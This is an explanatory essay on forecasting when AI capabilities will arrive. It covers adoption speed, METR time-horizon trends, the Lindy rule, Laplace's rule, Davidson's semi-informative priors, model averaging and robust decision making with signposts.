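The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last stage can take decades. When factories first bought electric motors, many replaced a central steam engine with a central motor and gained little. Large gains came only after owners redesigned whole factories around small motors and retrained their workers.

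Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and managers will want evidence that it is safe. They also warn against counting everyone who has tried AI as an adopter. In one survey they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, has since grown very quickly, by 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Customers are evidently finding uses for AI, although a few industries that use it heavily, such as software, could produce much of this growth while most others barely change.

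The overall growth rate can rise even if adoption is not speeding up at every company. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

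Slow adoption would delay AI's effects on the economy much more than its effects on AI research, since an AI company can start using its own model before releasing it. But slow adoption could also hold back research, because companies need revenue or investors' money to buy chips. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that hospitals and factories will adopt AI slowly, even if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will speed up research at AI laboratories.

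### Visible obstacles and missing ones

Some forecasters warn that listing obstacles tends to make forecasts too pessimistic. People can usually identify what is driving progress now and why that driver can't last, but they find it much harder to imagine what will replace it. Energy analysts made a similar mistake with solar power when they underestimated how long it could keep growing before limits slowed it.

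In early 2026, a post called *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI systems by rewarding success. Kokotajlo had expected a slowdown for the same reason. The prediction could still come true in 2027, but growth had not slowed by November, when METR's figure was a doubling every 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. If METR is right that AI's own help had become the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration by autumn 2026, that help may have replaced the growing use of reinforcement learning as a driver of progress.

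A model can also leave out real obstacles, because it includes only those its makers have thought of. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time developers need to train a new system after finding a better algorithm. Adding this time made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model's forecasts. The model's makers had already corrected their earlier mistake about diminishing returns. Both errors had made the forecasts too fast.

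Each warning applies to a different kind of obstacle. If reinforcement learning reaches a limit, developers can put more effort into other training methods, so a forecaster should expect them to find at least a partial substitute. A shortage of computing power would slow training, experiments and AI researchers at the same time, and better algorithms would have to make up for it. It therefore helps to ask how many routes to progress an obstacle would block.

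That question does not help with obstacles nobody has listed. Lifland allowed for these in December 2025 by setting his median about a year and a half later than the model's, partly because the model might contain unknown mistakes. In August 2026, Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%. Both chose the size of their adjustments by judgement.

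## Putting probabilities on obstacles nobody has identified

Forecasters can't estimate the probability of an unidentified obstacle from its causes, but they do know how long the trend has continued. They can use several rules to turn that record into a probability, so they don't have to rely on judgement alone.

### The Lindy rule

According to the Lindy rule, something of unknown lifespan will, at the median, last as long again as it has lasted so far. The name comes from a New York delicatessen whose regulars liked to predict how long comedians' careers would last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived a formula for the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). If a trend has lasted for a time T, the chance that it lasts at least t longer is

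P = T / (T + t)

Gott assumed that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's lifetime. There is a 1/2 chance that this moment falls in the first half, in which case the trend will continue for longer than it has already lasted. There is a 7/9 chance that it falls in the first seven-ninths, which leaves at least two more years for every seven that have passed.

Scott Alexander used the formula on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. If the AI trend began in 2019, it was seven years old, and it had a 22% chance (1 - 7/9) of ending within two years. Alexander argued that anyone who expects AI progress to stop sooner than this should either explain what will stop it or say why the rule doesn't apply.

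The median is seven more years, but the mean is infinite because the formula makes very long survival too likely. The formula gives the AI trend a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years. With a doubling every seven months, that would be 108 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 3 × 10^32, which is not believable for any measure of AI ability. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) warns against relying on the far end of the distribution because something outside the model may cut off the longest lifespans.

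Ord also gives a justification that suits obstacles better than Gott's appeal to a random moment. Suppose the chance that an obstacle ends the trend is the same every year, and is equally likely to be 30% or 3%. A trend with a 30% yearly risk has only an 8% chance of surviving seven years, while one with a 3% risk has an 81% chance. After seven years without an obstacle, the odds are therefore about ten to one that the risk is 3%, and the forecaster's estimate for the next year falls from 16.5% to 5.5%. The estimate falls because the forecaster has learned more about the risk, which has not itself changed. If every constant rate is equally likely at the start, the result is exactly T/(T + t).

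The risk that a trend will end may also rise as the trend gets older. If the risk rises in proportion to age, the chance that a trend of age T survives another t years becomes (T/(T + t))². A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life falls from seven years to 2.9. Ord shows that if the risk grows exponentially, the Lindy rule stops working altogether. A trend that needs ever larger budgets could face exponentially growing risk.

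### Broadway shows, world leaders and old dogs

Gott tested the formula on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows that were running on the day his 1993 paper appeared. The formula gives a 95% chance that something will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it already has. Ord reports that 42 of the shows had closed by 2016, all within that range. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott also checked the 313 national leaders in power on the same day. The formula had been right for 295 of the 312 cases settled by then, or 94.6%.

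These results are less impressive than they look, because the range is very wide. For a seven-year-old trend, it runs from about two months to 273 years.

The physicist Carlton Caves proposed a harder test, which he describes in *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008). He collected the ages of 24 dogs from people in his department and offered Gott a separate $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves bet that the dog would not live to twice its age. He gave Gott two-to-one odds, so if each dog had an even chance of doing so, Gott could expect to win $3,000 overall. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

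Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special and that the formula should work for a dog picked at random. It probably does, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know how long a particular old dog will live. Ord explains the difference with human lifespans. If you estimated that each person's remaining years equal their present age, your estimates would be too high as often as too low, but most would be badly wrong. The rule assumes that nothing else is known, but everyone knows roughly how long people and dogs live.

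Caves concluded that Gott's formula is reasonable only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. Forecasters know some time scales for AI, such as how long companies can keep increasing their spending. They know none for obstacles that nobody has thought of, so the formula is more suitable for those obstacles than for predicting how long an old dog will live, because the typical lifespan of dogs is known.

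The formula can still fail badly. In 1995, after 26 years of improvement in tokamak performance, it gave only a 4% chance that progress would end within a year, but a long stall began that year. This one failure doesn't refute the formula, which allowed for a small chance of a stall.

### When the trend began

The age of a trend depends on what counts as its beginning. Alexander wasn't sure whether to date rapid AI progress from 2017 or 2019. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists other landmarks that could be used instead. The table shows the results as of May 2026.

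| Starting point | Age of the trend | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The transformer, the design behind today's language models, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Large-scale training, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 33% |
| Models that reason step by step, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

A forecaster should choose a start date that matches the question. The date can be 2010 if the question is whether AI will keep improving at all, but it has to be much later if the question is whether time horizons will keep doubling about every four months, because growth that fast appears only in recent years in METR's data. With the later date, the formula gives much higher odds that the fast growth will end soon, though AI might only slow to its earlier pace.

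### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen on every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and took every possible chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. After S successes in n trials, the chance of success in the next trial is then

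(S + 1) / (n + 2)

For an obstacle that has not appeared in seven yearly trials, S is 0 and n is 7, so the chance that it appears next year is 1/9. The chance that it appears within two years is 20%, close to the 22% from Gott's formula.

The small difference comes from treating a year as one trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows how much the length of a trial can matter. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of another decade without one when a trial is a decade, and 52% when a trial is a year. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 50%, which is also what Gott's formula gives. In continuous time, with no earlier events, the two rules always give the same probabilities.

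Sevilla and Erdil also give a version for events that have happened before. If S events occurred in a fixed period T, the chance of none in the next t years is

(T / (T + t))^(S + 1)

This is useful for technologies that have stalled and recovered. Solar panels became cheaper from 1980 to 2010 with one interruption, the silicon shortage of the mid-2000s. In 2010 the formula would have given a 56% chance of ten more years without another stall, compared with 75% if the shortage had never happened.

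Both versions can be far too pessimistic about a very young trend. After one month of progress, they give even odds that the trend will end within another month. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule works worst when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule also starts from an implausible belief. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) found this by applying the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956, so by the end of 2020 they had failed for 64 years. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success by the end of 2036. But in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten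 years.

Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower figure, 1/N, based on how long comparable projects take. In the simplest version, the chance of no success in the next m years after n failed years is

(N + n - 1) / (N + n + m - 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's preferred value was 300, which cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%.

Davidson also counted attempts by percentage increases, either in the total work done by AI researchers or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many more attempts than a count of years suggests. The research version gave a probability of 8% and the computing version 15%. Davidson put a weight of 30% on each of these and on the version that counted years, and 10% on AGI being impossible. A simple weighted average comes to 8%, which was also the central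 estimate of his fuller calculation. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving. He meant the 8% as a starting point to be revised with that evidence, and five years of rapid progress since then justify a large revision.

A forecaster can apply the same formula to obstacles. Suppose they thought at the outset that trends of this kind had a 5% chance of breaking in their first year. After seven unbroken years, the chance of a break in the next two is 7%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. The initial belief changes the answer by nearly a factor of three, and seven years of data are too few to correct a wrong one.

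### Reference classes of past delays

A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to the present one to guide a forecast. Gott's forecasts for Bill Clinton's presidency show how much a reference class can help. In May 1993, Clinton had been in office for 127 days.

| Information used | 95% range for further days in office |
|---|---|
| Clinton's time in office so far | 3 to 4,953 |
| Also how long earlier presidents served | 72 to 4,295 |
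| Also election dates, term limits and past rates of death and resignation | 226 to 2,796 |

Clinton left office 2,795 days later, just inside the narrowest range. Knowing how long earlier presidents had served helped somewhat, though much less than knowing the rules of the office.

Technology forecasters have no comparable list. Davidson found eleven ambitious research efforts with a median completion time of 75 years, but that list leaves out projects that failed. Famous delays, such as those in computer chess and fusion, show that obstacles can hold a technology up for decades, but forecasters can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

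If somebody did collect a fair sample, Laplace's rule could turn it into a forecast. Suppose 20 comparable trends had reached their seventh year and five broke within the next two years. Under the rule, the chance of a break in that period would be (5+1)/(20+2), or 27%. The sample must include only trends that reached their seventh year, because trends that broke earlier provide little evidence about one that has already lasted that long.

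### A worked forecast

Suppose an AI capability needs six more doublings to reach some goal, and the trend has lasted seven years. The doubling time is equally likely to be four months or seven, so the trend would reach the goal in either 24 months or 42.

The trend also has to last that long. Gott's formula, with the trend's age as 84 months, gives

84 / (84 + 24) = 78%

84 / (84 + 42) = 67%

Each doubling time has a 50% chance of being right, so the fast case contributes 39 percentage points to the chance of arrival and the slow case 33. The chance of arrival is 39% within either 24 or 36 months, and 72% within 42. The jump at 42 months occurs only because the example allows just two doubling times. Assuming that any obstacle would stop the trend for good, the remaining 28% is the chance that the goal is never reached.

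Other reasonable assumptions give lower figures. If doublings take four months, the fast trend is probably only about three years old, and its chance of lasting another 24 months falls from 78% to 60%. Obstacles may also depend on how far a technology has advanced rather than on how much time has passed. Ord notes that the Lindy rule can apply to quantities other than time, such as an album's sales. Seven years at the slower rate amount to twelve doublings, so the chance of six more would be 12/18, or 67%, however quickly they come.

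| Assumption about obstacles | Within 36 months | Within 42 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's formula with a seven-year-old trend | 39% | 72% |
| Age counted in doublings | 33% | 67% |
| Fast trend only three years old | 30% | 63% |
| Risk rises in proportion to the trend's age | 30% | 52% |

The doubling time matters more than any of these choices. The chance of arrival within 36 months would be 78% under the first assumption if the doubling time were known to be four months, and zero if it were known to be seven. The goal matters just as much. Someone who thinks the useful level is eight times higher, and so requires nine doublings, would expect the slow trend to take 63 months to reach it.

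### Delays and the late tail

The worked forecast treats every obstacle as permanent, but many obstacles only delay a technology. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies the Lindy rule to such a delay. Some critics believe that today's language models can't lead to AGI and that researchers need another invention as important as the transformer. In May 2026 the transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of a comparable invention within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

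The worked forecast can include the same wait. Suppose the trend breaks at most once and, if it does, resumes at its old pace when researchers find a way around the obstacle. The table compares a permanent stop, a delay of exactly three years, and a wait that follows the Lindy rule with a median of nine years.

| Time from now | Permanent stop | Three-year delay | Lindy wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 39% | 39% | 39% |
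| 3.5 years | 72% | 72% | 74% |
| 5 years | 72% | 83% | 77% |
| 10 years | 72% | 100% | 84% |
| 20 years | 72% | 100% | 90% |
| 50 years | 72% | 100% | 96% |

The choice of how to model the wait makes almost no difference to the forecast for the first three and a half years, but it matters much more after that. With a Lindy wait, the median arrival date is three and a half years away, and there is a 10% chance that the technology takes more than twenty years.

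Published forecasts of AI often have the same shape. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) describes Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. Ord's median for AI able to transform the world was 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years.

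Such a forecast is easy to misreport. Ord complains that people who hear "four years" will think it means three to five, and will dismiss the forecaster when the date passes. Stating the chance of arrival within two, five and twenty years makes that mistake less likely.

### Multiplying many steps

Another way to allow for obstacles is to list everything that has to go right, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump a chance of about 2%. He won it in 2016.

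That result alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but the method tends to give low answers. Forecasters have to estimate the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps have succeeded. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than most people thought, so the odds at the fifth should be better than they looked at the start. People find it hard to imagine this far ahead and tend to reuse their present doubts at every step.

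Suppose a technology has to overcome ten obstacles and has a 90% chance of overcoming each one. If the obstacles are independent, the chance of overcoming them all is 0.9^10, or 35%. Now suppose that success depends largely on whether AI becomes good at research, and that there is a 50% chance it does. If it does, the chance of overcoming each obstacle is 99%, and if not, it is 81%. The overall chance for each obstacle is still 90%, but the chance of overcoming all ten rises to 51%. A long list of obstacles can also include steps that turn out to be unnecessary because there is another route.

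Leaving obstacles out has the opposite effect. A forecaster who lists only four of the ten independent obstacles gets 66%, almost twice the correct 35%. This is the more likely mistake when nobody knows the full list, and an extra factor for unlisted obstacles can correct it.

Forecasters can also count the same obstacle twice. In the worked forecast, the 78% chance of survival covers every obstacle that could have ended the trend in the past seven years, whether or not anyone had named it. Someone who multiplies it by a separate probability for a chip shortage is probably counting part of that risk twice. A separate factor makes sense only for a risk that is growing or has not applied until now.

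Davidson examined models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. They gave very low chances of success in the early years, but after a few decades the yearly chances they gave were within a factor of two of those from his simpler model. The models did not specify how many steps researchers had already completed, so they allowed for the possibility that only one remained.

### Averaging different models

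A forecaster with several defensible models can average their probabilities instead of choosing one model. Averaging the four versions of the worked forecast gives a probability of 33% within 36 months and 64% within 42 months.

The squared error of an average forecast is never worse than the average squared error of the models behind it. Suppose one model gives an event a 30% chance and another gives it 80%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.265, while a forecast of 55% scores 0.2025. If it doesn't happen, the two scores average 0.365, and the 55% forecast scores 0.3025. The improvement is 0.0625 either way, and it grows with the square of the gap between the two forecasts. But in both cases, the more accurate model still scores better than the 55% forecast.

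Since nobody knows beforehand which model will be best, averaging their forecasts usually helps. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong reviewed thirty comparisons in 2001 and found that averaging reduced errors by about 12% compared with the typical single forecast. In the M4 competition of 2018, which tested methods on 100,000 real data series, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. Most of these tests looked only a few months or years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered longer periods, and its median forecast also did much better than individual ones.

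Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share. Every solar cost projection that Way and colleagues examined was too pessimistic, so no average of them could have been right. All four versions of the worked forecast assume that six doublings are enough. To protect against that assumption being wrong, a forecaster would have to include models that define the goal differently.

A forecaster can also update the weights as evidence comes in. Davidson reduced the weight of each model according to how strongly it had predicted that AGI would already exist. A forecaster can do the same with obstacles by reducing the weight of models that gave a high probability to the trend breaking by now.

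### Robust decision making

Some decisions don't require a single agreed forecast. Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making for cases of deep uncertainty. It is a method for finding actions available today that would turn out reasonably well in many different futures.

Analysts use a computer to generate hundreds or even millions of scenarios. They then test each plan in all of them, find the scenarios where it does badly, and revise it. Lempert and colleagues applied this method to economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. None of the fixed policies they tested performed well across the scenarios. The successful plan set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted policy every year to meet them, unless the cost became too high. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, call this cost limit a safety valve.

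The researchers also asked a group of RAND experts to invent surprises that would break with current trends, and tested the plan against those. Such tests can expose weaknesses that the original scenarios missed, but they cover only surprises that somebody can imagine.

Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan for the same future. Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare for AI that can do most office work. The costs below, in billions of dollars, are invented.

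| Plan | AI arrives in 2 years | AI arrives in 10 years | AI doesn't arrive within 30 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 10 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 40 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Prepare in stages | 15 | 11 | 3 | 5 |

Preparing in stages costs at most $5 billion more than the cheapest plan in each of the three futures, though it is never the cheapest itself. If the two later futures are equally likely, it has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of arrival in two years is between 7% and 50%. So two people can agree on this plan even if they disagree strongly about AI, with one putting that chance at 10% and the other at 45%.

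A single best guess would be a poor basis for this decision. Kokotajlo's March forecast gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term and 37% for later. A government that planned only for the most likely of these periods would probably be planning for the wrong one. Ord recommends that governments do more to prepare for early arrival, when they would be least ready, without giving up projects that take longer to produce results. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project would keep about four-fifths of its expected value even if AI's arrival would make it worthless.

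### Signposts fixed in advance

An adaptive plan needs signposts, which are measurements planners use to decide when to change course. For each signpost, planners should decide beforehand what to measure, what threshold matters, when to check it and what to do if the measurement reaches it. Otherwise people who dislike the result can argue that the measure was flawed or that the threshold should have been higher.

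Suppose the longest time horizon is now 40 hours and a government wants to know whether it is doubling every four months, doubling every seven months or not growing.

| Months from now | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 113 hours | 72 hours | 40 hours |
| 12 | 320 hours | 131 hours | 40 hours |
| 24 | 2,560 hours | 431 hours | 40 hours |

METR's estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. After six months, a single measurement might not tell even the fast trend apart from no growth. After a year it probably could, but it still couldn't reliably tell the two growth rates apart. After two years the difference would be clear, but by then the fast trend would have completed the six doublings in the worked forecast. A government that needs a year to respond would therefore have to act on weak evidence or pay for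 better measurements.

Signposts can also stop working. A plan that depended only on METR's time horizons would have failed in early 2026, when METR ran short of hard tasks. Planners can reduce this risk by naming a second measure, such as how well AI systems perform on a company's real projects, and by deciding what to do if both are inconclusive.

### Can robust planning become an excuse not to forecast?

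Critics could object that robust planning makes it too easy to avoid a forecast. Officials who don't want to act can declare the future unknowable, commission scenarios and promise to watch the signposts. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an August 2026 interview, lists several common mistakes, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual and choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good.

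Minimising the largest regret has a serious weakness because it ignores how likely each future is. Suppose someone adds a future in which preparing in stages costs $60 billion more than preparing fully now. The largest regret for the staged plan rises from $5 billion to at least $60 billion, even if that future has a one in a million chance. Planners must either leave such futures out or give them little weight, and both require a rough forecast of how likely they are.

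Lempert and colleagues' method still requires some of that judgement. After finding a promising plan, they identify the futures in which it fails and describe what decision-makers would be betting on if they ignored those futures. In the example above, a government that prefers to wait is betting that the chance of AI arriving within two years is below 7%. It can't defend that choice by saying that nobody knows when AI will arrive, because waiting makes sense only if early arrival is very unlikely.

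Waiting for more certainty doesn't solve the problem either. Ord expects the uncertainty about transformative AI to last until it is almost here, when there would be time only for hasty measures. He compares officials who pick a convenient date for its arrival with a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. To prepare an evacuation, the mayor needs to know that the chance isn't one in a million, but not whether it is 15% or 25%.
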